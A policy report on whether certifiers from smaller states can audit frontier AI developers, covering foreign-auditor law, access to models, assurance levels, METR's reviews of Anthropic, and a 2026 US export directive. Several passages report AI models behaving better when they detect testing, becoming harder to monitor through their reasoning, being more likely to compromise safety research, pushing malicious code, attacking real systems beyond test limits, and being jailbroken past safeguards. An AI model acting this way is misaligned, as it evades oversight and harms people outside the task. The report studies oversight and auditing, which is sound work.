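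Accreditors in different countries interpret ISO/IEC 42001 in much the same way, but the network has no equivalent standard for frontier safety. Until someone writes one, foreign accreditors would not know what they were agreeing to recognize, although Norway's accreditor could endorse an Oslo firm's work on frontier models.

### What the AI laws say about foreign certifiers

American lawmakers have mostly ignored foreign certifiers, which leaves these certifiers more room to operate than one might expect. European Union law has an article on foreign certifiers, but it does not cover frontier models as such.

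| Law or bill | Conditions for a foreign certifier | Effect of foreign audits or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Competence and no financial ties to the developer; no nationality condition | Only federal rules can replace the state's own; silent on foreign certificates |
| California's SB 813 | Designation criteria due by 2028; silent on foreign auditors | Similar audits may count if they meet California's requirements |
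| California's AB 1405 | Registration from 2029; no nationality condition | Auditors list their accreditations; silent on any legal effect |
| FRONTIER Act, licensing sections | Federal licence for independent verification organizations (IVOs); no nationality or ownership limit | Silent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An agreement between the EU and the certifier's home state | An authorised foreign body can do the work of a European one |

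The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to be a "third party" with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It does not require a licence, accreditation or an American address. The House passed this text by 110 votes to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment to it. As written, a qualified firm from Oslo could sign an Illinois audit in 2028 without Norwegian or US federal officials negotiating an agreement.

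The act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, which could cause trouble for a state-owned certifier. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, owns shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. The act does not specify whether an owner's investments count as the auditor's own, so a certifier owned by the Norwegian state might want a legal opinion before auditing Google. DNV would not have this particular problem because it is owned by a foundation.

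Illinois is much stricter about accepting foreign rules. Its emergency management agency can let developers comply by following other requirements, but only if those are federal laws, regulations or guidance. A developer that satisfied every Norwegian or European rule would still need an Illinois audit. The auditor could presumably use an earlier foreign examination as evidence, though the act has no provision on this.

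Foreign standards can influence developers more easily than foreign certificates can. Each developer must explain in its safety framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and must then follow that framework. If a developer adopted a Norwegian certifier's test in its framework, an American auditor would have to check whether the developer followed through. The Norwegian firm could then influence the developer without doing the audit or winning recognition for its own certificate.

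California's SB 813 defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation, with no requirement on where it is based. The definition does not list government agencies, so it is unclear whether a foreign public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could qualify. The state's Government Operations Agency still has to write the criteria for IVOs and could impose conditions on foreign applicants.

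The law tells the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable. In GovBuddy's copy of the text, the agency may let people reuse audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if those audits also satisfy California's. The clause does not limit this to American audits. But it appears in the section on designating IVOs, so it may mainly help auditors reuse paperwork from their accreditation. It does not clearly let a developer submit a Norwegian certificate instead of a Californian audit, and the agency would have to decide how broadly to interpret the clause.

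Under AB 1405, registered auditors list any accreditations they hold and describe the standards they use, which may include those of international bodies. The law gives foreign accreditations no legal weight. It favours some local competitors, because accountants need a Californian licence or authorisation to qualify for its exemptions. According to the text on CalMatters, auditors without an exemption have to report any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. If a developer kept a foreign firm away from sensitive files, the firm would have to disclose this to its client in writing.

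The federal FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has adequate methods. The licensing sections of the U.S. House text do not limit an IVO's nationality or ownership, but the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and could try to add such limits. An auditor would not need a licence to carry out the bill's basic compliance audit, which would also apply to smaller developers. The bill's description of this auditor closely follows the Illinois act.

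The bill would also let a licensed IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, as long as it remained responsible for the result. An Oslo firm with unusual expertise in testing models could therefore work for an American IVO. It would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the American firm would sign the report. In practice, this would mean accepting a foreign test report, and such work might be the easiest first job for a newcomer.

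Under the EU's AI Act, authorised organisations called "notified bodies" check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices. A notified body must normally be established under the law of a member state, according to SpringLex's *Article 31 Requirements relating to notified bodies* (2024). Article 39 of the Act, which is unrelated to the article Tesla used, makes an exception for bodies in countries that have concluded an agreement with the EU. Those bodies must meet the same requirements or offer an equivalent level of compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reproduces this wording and a recital, or explanatory passage, that supports mutual recognition in line with the EU's World Trade Organization commitments.

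Norway has an advantage because it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most EU product law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Once the AI Act applies in Norway through the EEA agreement, the country should be able to appoint notified bodies much as a member state does. Singapore, Canada and Israel would need agreements with the EU that cover AI.

None of this would give a certifier much power over a frontier developer. The European Commission's *Article 39* page places the article in the chapter on high-risk systems, while separate rules govern general-purpose models. Those rules don't require a notified body to certify the model, so even a certifier in the EU has no such certificate to issue. A foreign body could affect a frontier developer only indirectly, by failing a product that used the developer's model for a high-risk purpose.

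### Why governments accept or refuse foreign certificates

A government that accepts a foreign certificate gives up some control but keeps most of the risk. If an Oslo certifier wrongly approves a model, people in Canada may be harmed, and Canada cannot dismiss the certifier's managers. Canada will want to know which rules the certifier applied and who checks its work. The Common Criteria arrangement and ordinary EU vehicle approval both set common rules and provide for supervision of certifiers. Tesla's software went beyond the EU's common rules, so other states could choose whether to recognise its approval, and larger states examined it again. Frontier AI has neither agreed rules nor established supervision, so any early recognition of certificates would probably be optional too.

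Shared rules do not guarantee that certificates will be recognised abroad. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising new Swiss certificates for medical devices, although Switzerland had closely aligned its rules with the EU's. Swiss certifiers were as competent as before, but the EU had refused to update the recognition agreement while a broader treaty with Switzerland remained unsettled. Switzerland ended the talks on that treaty the day recognition stopped. A smaller state that relied on one large partner to recognise its AI certificates would run the same risk.

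There is also less commercial pressure for recognition in AI than in cars. The RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components. Repeating them in each of the other 26 member states would add 1.3 million more. If a dozen frontier developers each needed a yearly audit in ten countries, they would need only 120 audits a year. At $3 million each, ten audits would cost a developer 0.1% of its revenue if it earned $30 billion a year.

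The better argument for recognition in AI is that expert examiners are scarce and every extra visit puts confidential information at risk. Delay would also matter if countries required certificates before release, since waiting for ten examinations in a row could cost a large developer far more than the fees. The Illinois audit does not delay releases, so it does not give developers this second reason to ask for recognition.

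The US government could refuse foreign certificates because it distrusts the certifier's home state. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, voted to stop recognising testing laboratories owned or controlled by governments it regards as foreign adversaries, including China's. The laboratories had needed accreditation to be recognised, but it did not protect them. Norway and Singapore are not among those adversaries, but a future administration could still decide that no foreign firm should judge models with military uses, or could withhold recognition to win concessions in a trade dispute.

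American auditors would have a commercial reason to support such a rule. Once several domestic firms hold licences, they could describe a foreign competitor as a security risk even if its staff were trustworthy. The FRONTIER Act would at least make the problem visible by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on barriers to entering the IVO market.

China has its own reasons to refuse foreign certificates. It is outside the Common Criteria arrangement and generally requires Chinese bodies to issue its compulsory product certificates. The Dutch approval of Tesla's software did not secure approval in China, where Claims Journal reports that regulatory hurdles delayed the company's plans until it began a limited release on 4 December. Chinese officials might also expect a Norwegian certifier to obey Western sanctions, as DNV did in Russia. They would have little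 reason to let it decide whether a Chinese developer could sell in China.

Trade law would give a smaller state little help. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers encourages members to accept one another's test results, but only if they are satisfied that the results are as reliable as their own. It also covers only goods, and lawyers could dispute whether an AI model used over the internet counts as a good.

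### What a smaller state could secure anyway

The easiest recognition to get is permission to work under another jurisdiction's rules. A certifier from a smaller state could compete for Illinois audits from 2028 and register in California by 2029, both without a treaty with the United States. Congress could end this work by overriding the Illinois and California laws, although the FRONTIER Act in its current form would replace it with a federal audit that foreign firms could also bid for.

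This would give the certifier experience and a track record, but little freedom to set its own terms. To give it more freedom, smaller states could recognise one another's certificates. They would first have to agree on a few tests and a minimum level of access for examiners, then let teams from each state review the others' certifiers, as accreditation bodies do. Each government could then buy only frontier models certified in at least one participating state.

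Recognition would make such a requirement much more attractive to a developer. If six states each spent $50 million a year with the developer and each required its own $3 million examination, the examinations would cost the developer 6% of its sales in each state. If all six accepted one certificate, the developer would pay for a single examination, which would cost 1% of its $300 million in combined sales. It would also have to admit one team of examiners instead of six, which might matter more to it than the money. The certifier would gain leverage too, because refusing a certificate would put the whole $300 million at risk.

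The developer might look for the easiest certifier among the six. The states could limit this by accepting only certificates that met their common minimum, and by giving every member the examiner's full report in confidence. Any member could then refuse a certificate, provided it named the weakness it wanted the developer to fix. France's objections to Tesla's software show that a refusal can produce specific changes, although France had a far larger market than most members of such a group would.

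Private insurers and banks could accept certificates sooner, since they do not have to wait for six governments to agree. An insurer in London could offer better terms to companies that use a certified model, even if no public authority recognised the certificate. But the insurer would want evidence that certified models caused fewer losses, which a new certifier would not have. The smaller states could help by paying for the first examinations and, if the developers agreed, letting insurers study the results.

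## Access to models and evidence across borders

A surveyor can climb into a ship's tanks and measure the steel, which corrodes at the same rate whether or not it is being inspected. An AI certifier that examined only the model on sale would miss much of the risk. If the certifier is foreign, the developer's government may also block its access entirely. The fifth premise, that the certifier sees enough to judge, is therefore harder to satisfy in AI than in shipping.

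### What a certifier has to see

A developer runs many models at once, and the riskiest may never be released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased system known only as Model 2. Internal tools can also have wider permissions than the public product, so a certifier needs to know which models the company uses internally and what they can access.

Training records can show whether a developer trained a model on the questions that testers later asked it. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Security matters because a thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's filters. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier developers that have already lost research secrets to theft. The certifier also needs to interview staff, because reading a rule about when to delay a release is little help in judging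 whether managers follow it.

Classification societies check a ship's plans and visit the yard as well as inspecting the finished ship. Foreign spies are seldom interested in those plans, but rival developers and governments are both interested in the details of frontier models. Developers therefore often have the strongest reasons to protect the evidence that an AI certifier most needs.

### Four levels of assurance

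Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), in which the confidence an audit can provide depends on the auditors' access. Like the levels in the Common Criteria, AALs measure how thoroughly auditors examined a product, not how safe it is.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors see | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, with and without its filters; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
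| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings; sample logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, and any process or decision the auditors choose to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
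| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | New methods of evasion; hardware compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, while taking most of the company's own statements on trust. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that nobody is trying to deceive them. At AAL-3, auditors should catch most concealment. At AAL-4, they assume from the start that the company is cheating, and Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying an arms control treaty.

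In January 2026 they thought auditors could reach only AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Cost estimates for such audits are very uncertain, but even $5 million a year is less than 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $30 billion. A smaller state could pay for the audits itself, but it would have more trouble finding specialists and getting permission for them to examine the models and evidence.

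### What METR could and could not establish

METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 shows what auditors can conclude with different amounts of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

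Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, a reason that will no longer hold as models improve. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They thought its methods fell far short of what is needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that those methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

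The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a certifier with only the public version would have judged Anthropic too favourably. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change when the company checked the review before publication.

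METR obtained much deeper access that month. The Japanese news editor Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. If each of the six cost $400,000 a year, the team would cost $2.4 million a year, roughly in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the higher levels.

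METR used the deeper access for two publications on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company has an interest in deciding that it has not crossed its own threshold, so an outside examiner is most useful for this kind of judgement.

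Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the evidence.

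METR's conclusions in November were better informed than those in October but harder for anyone else to verify. A government deciding whether to recognise a certificate based on such work would have the same difficulty unless it could read the full report in confidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. The complaint about access is the hardest to answer. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR lacks their legal powers and depends on Anthropic's consent.

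### Why a certificate ages quickly

A ship's class certificate is valid for five years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can change the risk without changing the model, by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter.

METR has repeatedly had trouble keeping its reviews current. It had to review Anthropic's sabotage risk report twice because Anthropic revised the 11 February version by 3 March (METR, 2026). METR's 20 October review covered models that existed on 15 July, 97 days earlier, and Anthropic had released another model, Mythos 5.1, in the meantime.

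Suppose a developer makes one significant change a month, and each change has a 10% chance of invalidating something in the certificate. The certificate would have a 73% chance of still holding after three months and a 28% chance after a year. A yearly audit like the one Illinois requires would be out of date for much of the year.

Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates that list the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, review each major release when it happens, and use software to monitor smaller changes continuously. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new examination. The scheme also relies on the certifier staying connected to the developer's systems, so a foreign certifier would need year-round permission.

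Tests also become obsolete. In June 2026 Anthropic studied a hacking demonstration that had alarmed the US government and found that every model it tried could reproduce it, including the older and much weaker Haiku 4.5. Once every model passes a test, certifiers can't use it to tell which model is more dangerous. They therefore have to keep writing harder tests, whereas a surveyor can use the same ultrasonic gauge for years.

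Some models can also tell when they are being tested, as Transluce's experiment suggested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Britain's AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in AISI's tests. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could awareness of the tests.

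AISI's findings of December 2026 point to the broader difficulty that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. At OpenAI, Pachocki (2026) similarly expects, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

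A model's written reasoning is one of the few things an AAL-1 auditor sees besides the model's answers. If that evidence loses value, auditors will need deeper access to stay as confident as they are now. That would be a problem for a remote certifier hoping to rely on the shallowest level of access.

### The June 2026 export directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. AISI and several private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, part of an effort that took thousands of hours in total.

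Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

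The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought the finding was minor because weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the order's most likely basis. The law lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had often used such letters to control sales of chips to China, but never to bar every foreigner from a product.

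Britain asked for an exemption from the US export controls, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reports. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. The letter lifting them ended the licence requirement for exports, "including deemed export", according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

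Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a deemed export. A Norwegian examiner working in Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have been in the same position as a colleague in Oslo. An American employee of the Norwegian firm might have been allowed to continue, but could have needed a licence to show the evidence to the managers in Oslo who had to make the decision.

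The order also followed from a safety finding, so a foreign examiner that reported a serious weakness could prompt an order that shut it out before it could check the repair. In June, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tested it before the government lifted the controls.

A developer with a legal deadline for its audit would notice this risk. If it hired a Norwegian firm and an order arrived halfway through the audit, it might have to start again with an American firm. Hiring the American firm from the start would be safer, even if the Norwegian one were slightly better.

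The controls lasted 18 days, but officials kept a say in who could use new models. The administration had asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House called participation voluntary, while CNBC's sources disagreed.

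AISI lost access in September because of a request, with no known order behind it. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Before the request became public, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, had reported on 9 September that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. The gap in access to Anthropic's models was therefore probably longer than the two and a half weeks between the first report of the request and Britain's announcement that testing would continue. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lacked access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

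### Ways to let a foreign examiner in

A certifier benefits from being based abroad mainly because neither the developer nor the US government can easily give orders to its decision-makers. Some of the arrangements that could give it access to models and evidence would remove this advantage.

Vetting the examiners is the simplest option. Background checks and confidentiality agreements, with penalties for leaks, would address a developer's fear that an examiner might pass secrets to a rival. These measures would not have helped in June, when the directive excluded even Anthropic's own foreign staff. A vetted examiner would also need a personal export licence, preferably issued before any dispute began. The certifier would remain fully foreign, and the US government could not dictate its verdict, though it could veto individual examiners and withdraw their licences.

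Developers can also keep sensitive evidence in secure rooms on their own premises, where examiners use monitored company devices and take nothing away. Companies considering a merger already use a similar method when they have a separate "clean team" study the other side's secrets. Brundage and colleagues also propose dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything. Auditors need to keep their tests hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

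With a secure room, the examiners' employer can remain abroad and make the final decisions there, but its managers in Oslo would have to rely on summaries. The room protects secrets well, but it does not remove restrictions based on the examiners' nationality, because the deemed export rule still applies inside it.

Instead of sending an examiner, the certifier could also send test questions to be run on a protected computer at the developer's end, and receive only the scores. AISI and Anthropic have tried software of this kind, called PySyft, on specialised chips that hide each side's information from the other, but so far only with small systems that are not in commercial use. The foreign certifier would keep control of its standards and judgement, and the method might need only a narrow licence. But it suits the measurements of an AAL-1 audit better than the interviews and open-ended inquiries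 of the higher levels.

The certifier could instead set up an American subsidiary with American staff. This is the most reliable way to solve the nationality problem, but it also reduces the certifier's independence from Washington the most. If only the subsidiary's staff may see the evidence, they will in practice make the decision, even if the parent organisation formally has that authority. The US government can give them orders, and American courts can compel them to hand over their files.

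Foreign-owned American defence contractors already work under a strict version of this arrangement. In a "proxy agreement", US citizens with security clearances run the company, and the foreign owner gives up most of its control. An AI certifier on these terms could still use a standard written in Oslo and money from the Norwegian government, which would protect it from some commercial pressure, but it would have little protection from the US government.

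The last option is an agreement between governments. University of Surrey researchers who studied the June directive recommend this over relying on commercial contracts for access. An agreement could name the certifiers and the kinds of evidence they may see, and require several months' notice before either side suspends access. The certifier would stay foreign, but its government might hesitate to let it publish a report that could upset the next round of talks.

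Britain's experience suggests how much such an agreement would be worth. AISI had cooperated with American developers for years and had a close ally in Washington, but it still needed talks between the two governments to regain its access. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was very confident about testing the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about that.

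Agreements between countries without frontier developers are easier to get, but they can't substitute for an agreement with the US government. UK AISI announced partnerships with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and with Germany in June. The partners can share methods and findings, but none of them can order OpenAI or Anthropic to admit an examiner.

A smaller state would probably do best to combine licences for named examiners with secure rooms, and to write both into an agreement with the United States. The certifier should also plan for the agreement to fail, for example by having its certificates lapse publicly if it loses access for more than 30 days. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Doing so would be unfair to a developer obeying its government, so in that case the certifier should announce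 only that it can no longer vouch for the model.

The most thorough audits would be the hardest to open to foreign certifiers. An AAL-1 audit can take place mostly online, but Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to need government involvement and perhaps security clearances. They also think it may need auditors from several jurisdictions, especially if the United States and China want to verify each other's promises. A certifier from a third country may therefore have its best chance of deep access under a treaty between two countries that don't trust each other's auditors.

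### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

Borders matter much less for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. An examiner in Oslo can study such a model's internals, retrain it and remove its safeguards without permission, and no government can take back a copy the examiner has already downloaded. American officials have also left these models out of their plans to review new models before release, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

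A published model file does not change, so findings about it stay accurate for longer. A second laboratory can repeat the tests on an identical copy, which would make checks like those in Gujarat inexpensive. But customers may use altered copies with the safeguards removed, and a certificate for the original provides little information about those copies.

The weights also reveal little about the company. The certifier would have roughly the access to one model that AAL-3 requires, but might not have even the organisation chart and staff list that come with AAL-1. It could not see unreleased models or training records, or ask managers why they had released the model. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, so a bad finding can influence only its next release. To influence the current one, the certifier would have to get access from the developer before publication,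 as it would with a closed model.

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the June directive made them more attractive abroad. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says they would be an appealing back-up for some uses, because a user who holds the weights runs relatively little risk. He also says that no other country comes close to America's capacity in chips and data centres. A smaller state whose ministries use Chinese models as a back-up would have good reason to pay for an independent examination of them, and could begin without Beijing's permission.

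Foreign auditors would find it much harder to get access to a Chinese developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside frontier developers, with four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which is Chinese. China restricts the transfer of important data abroad, and its broad laws on state secrets and espionage would make foreign auditors' work risky.

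Financial auditing offers one precedent for overcoming such restrictions. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from freely examining the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors see the papers in Hong Kong. No smaller state could make a comparable threat. A Chinese developer might still invite an examiner from Singapore to reassure foreign customers, but the developer would decide how much the examiner saw.

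## What smaller states bring: neutrality, expertise and bargaining power

A frontier developer can usually find examiners at home, so it needs a reason to admit one from Oslo or Singapore. People who expect smaller states to matter tend to give three reasons: neutrality between the United States and China, experience certifying other dangerous industries, and bargaining power. Norway or the Netherlands might claim all three, but each claim needs different evidence, and a state that uses its bargaining power may lose its neutrality.

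A certifier is neutral if neither Washington nor Beijing expects its verdicts to favour the other. Neutrality differs from independence, which concerns the certifier's relationship with the developer. Even if a certifier refused every payment from OpenAI, Beijing might still believe it serves an American ally. If both governments gave the certifier similar access and accepted findings against themselves, that would be good evidence of neutrality.

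Expertise means being able to find or fix problems that the developer's own staff and American examiners would have missed. A long record in shipping shows that a certifier can write rules and manage surveyors, but to show expertise in frontier AI, it would have to point to a flaw it found first or a method others adopted.

A state has bargaining power over a developer, or the developer's government, if it can credibly threaten to hurt them by withholding something, such as government contracts, chipmaking machines, a data centre site or investment. A concession won this way would be evidence of that power. A certifier has little such power of its own and mostly depends on a government for it.

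### Testers and certifiers already at work

Irregular, an Israeli company that measures how well AI models can hack, works closest to the frontier. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, they approached executives at leading AI companies and offered to help with their hardest security problems before charging. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that the company has about 35 employees and has tested unreleased models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

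Irregular tests models and leaves the developer to decide what to do about the results, so it is not a certifier. It also may not count as fully Israeli. The American venture funds Sequoia and Redpoint led its $80 million funding round, and if they have the power to replace its managers, it is partly controlled from the United States.

The Swiss firms work further from the frontier. SGS, an inspection company in Geneva, certifies companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, so it examines policies and records more than models. LatticeFlow, in Zurich, helped two research institutes turn the principles of the EU's AI Act into a public set of tests called COMPL-AI. In 2024 the three ran the tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which were already available and required no special access.

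Singapore's government set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to develop free testing tools. In a 2025 pilot, the foundation matched 16 testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank. The testers examined whether each application worked safely in its setting and had little reason to investigate how a frontier developer had trained the underlying model.

Simula, a Norwegian research centre, has examined developers' documents without their help. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's report on the two models with earlier ones and with reports from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. They also objected that Anthropic had put a reassuring headline above AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as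 older versions to compromise safety research.

Simula lacked AISI's privileged access but could still draw attention to a result that a casual reader might have missed. The finding did not stop Anthropic from releasing the models, since it appeared in the release documents, and Simula published its criticism too late to affect the release.

### Whether the tests changed anything

A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, is a natural place to look for evidence that certifiers steer safety practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Irregular's tests in some detail. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular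 saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges.

OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached, and strengthened its safeguards. Irregular's results contributed to the assessment, but the card's account of them doesn't mention OpenAI changing the model, its safeguards or its release because of them.

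OpenAI would probably have given Astra the same rating without Irregular. A model can qualify as Critical by developing working attacks on many hardened, critical systems without human help. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into the official release of a browser after 41 hours and gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These results fit the definition better than Irregular's do. A developer that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's results, because Irregular saw no attack succeed on a fully hardened target.

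According to the same card, OpenAI's automated searches found new ways around Astra's safeguards, and the company did add protections against them. Four private organisations also looked for such jailbreaks but found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

Irregular may have had more influence on how developers protect their models from theft. In June 2025, it announced a joint paper with Anthropic on using specialised computing technology to protect model weights and users' data. This would count as steering if Anthropic adopted a protection it would otherwise have lacked, but a joint paper does not show that it did.

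None of this is a confirmed case of a tester from a smaller state steering a frontier developer. That is only weak evidence that it never happens, because developers seldom disclose what they would have done without an outside test. For example, a developer might fix a flaw after a private call from Irregular without disclosing the call.

Irregular's most visible effect on developers came from a mistake. For one exercise, it invented a company for models to attack, but the company's name matched a real internet domain. The test environment was connected to the internet, and some models attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic found three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

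On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it arranges outside tests, including how it isolates them and when it stops them. Irregular was only one cause. The day before, AISI had told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of one of its own exercises, and the Hugging Face incident had already exposed similar weaknesses at OpenAI. The review may improve safety, but it isn't evidence that Irregular is a skilled examiner, since a careless tester could also have prompted it.

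Anthropic's review also missed some test runs. Anthropic (2026) reports that it found them in August while assembling transcripts for an outside examination by METR, and that they contained a fourth incident. This supports the case for outside examination, but because METR is American, it doesn't show that being based abroad gives an examiner any advantage.

### What older industries can teach

Irregular's test went wrong because a network had an internet connection it should not have had, a check of the invented name missed a real domain, and the attacks were hard to spot in logs already full of deliberate hacking. These failures had little to do with understanding AI. Irregular now plans to recheck each test before every run, agree the set-up more clearly with clients and have a separate team challenge its assumptions. An oil platform inspector would find these precautions familiar, so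 experience from older industries could help make the tests themselves safer, even if the inspector knew little about language models.

DNV claims that such experience also helps in judging AI. In a March 2026 paper on trustworthy AI, it recommends examining the whole system in which an AI model works, including the people and equipment around it. An assessor breaks the risk into parts, links each safety claim to evidence and assumptions, and updates the assessment as the system changes. For a robotaxi, the assessor would ask how often the software makes errors, how the car detects them, and who can stop the car.

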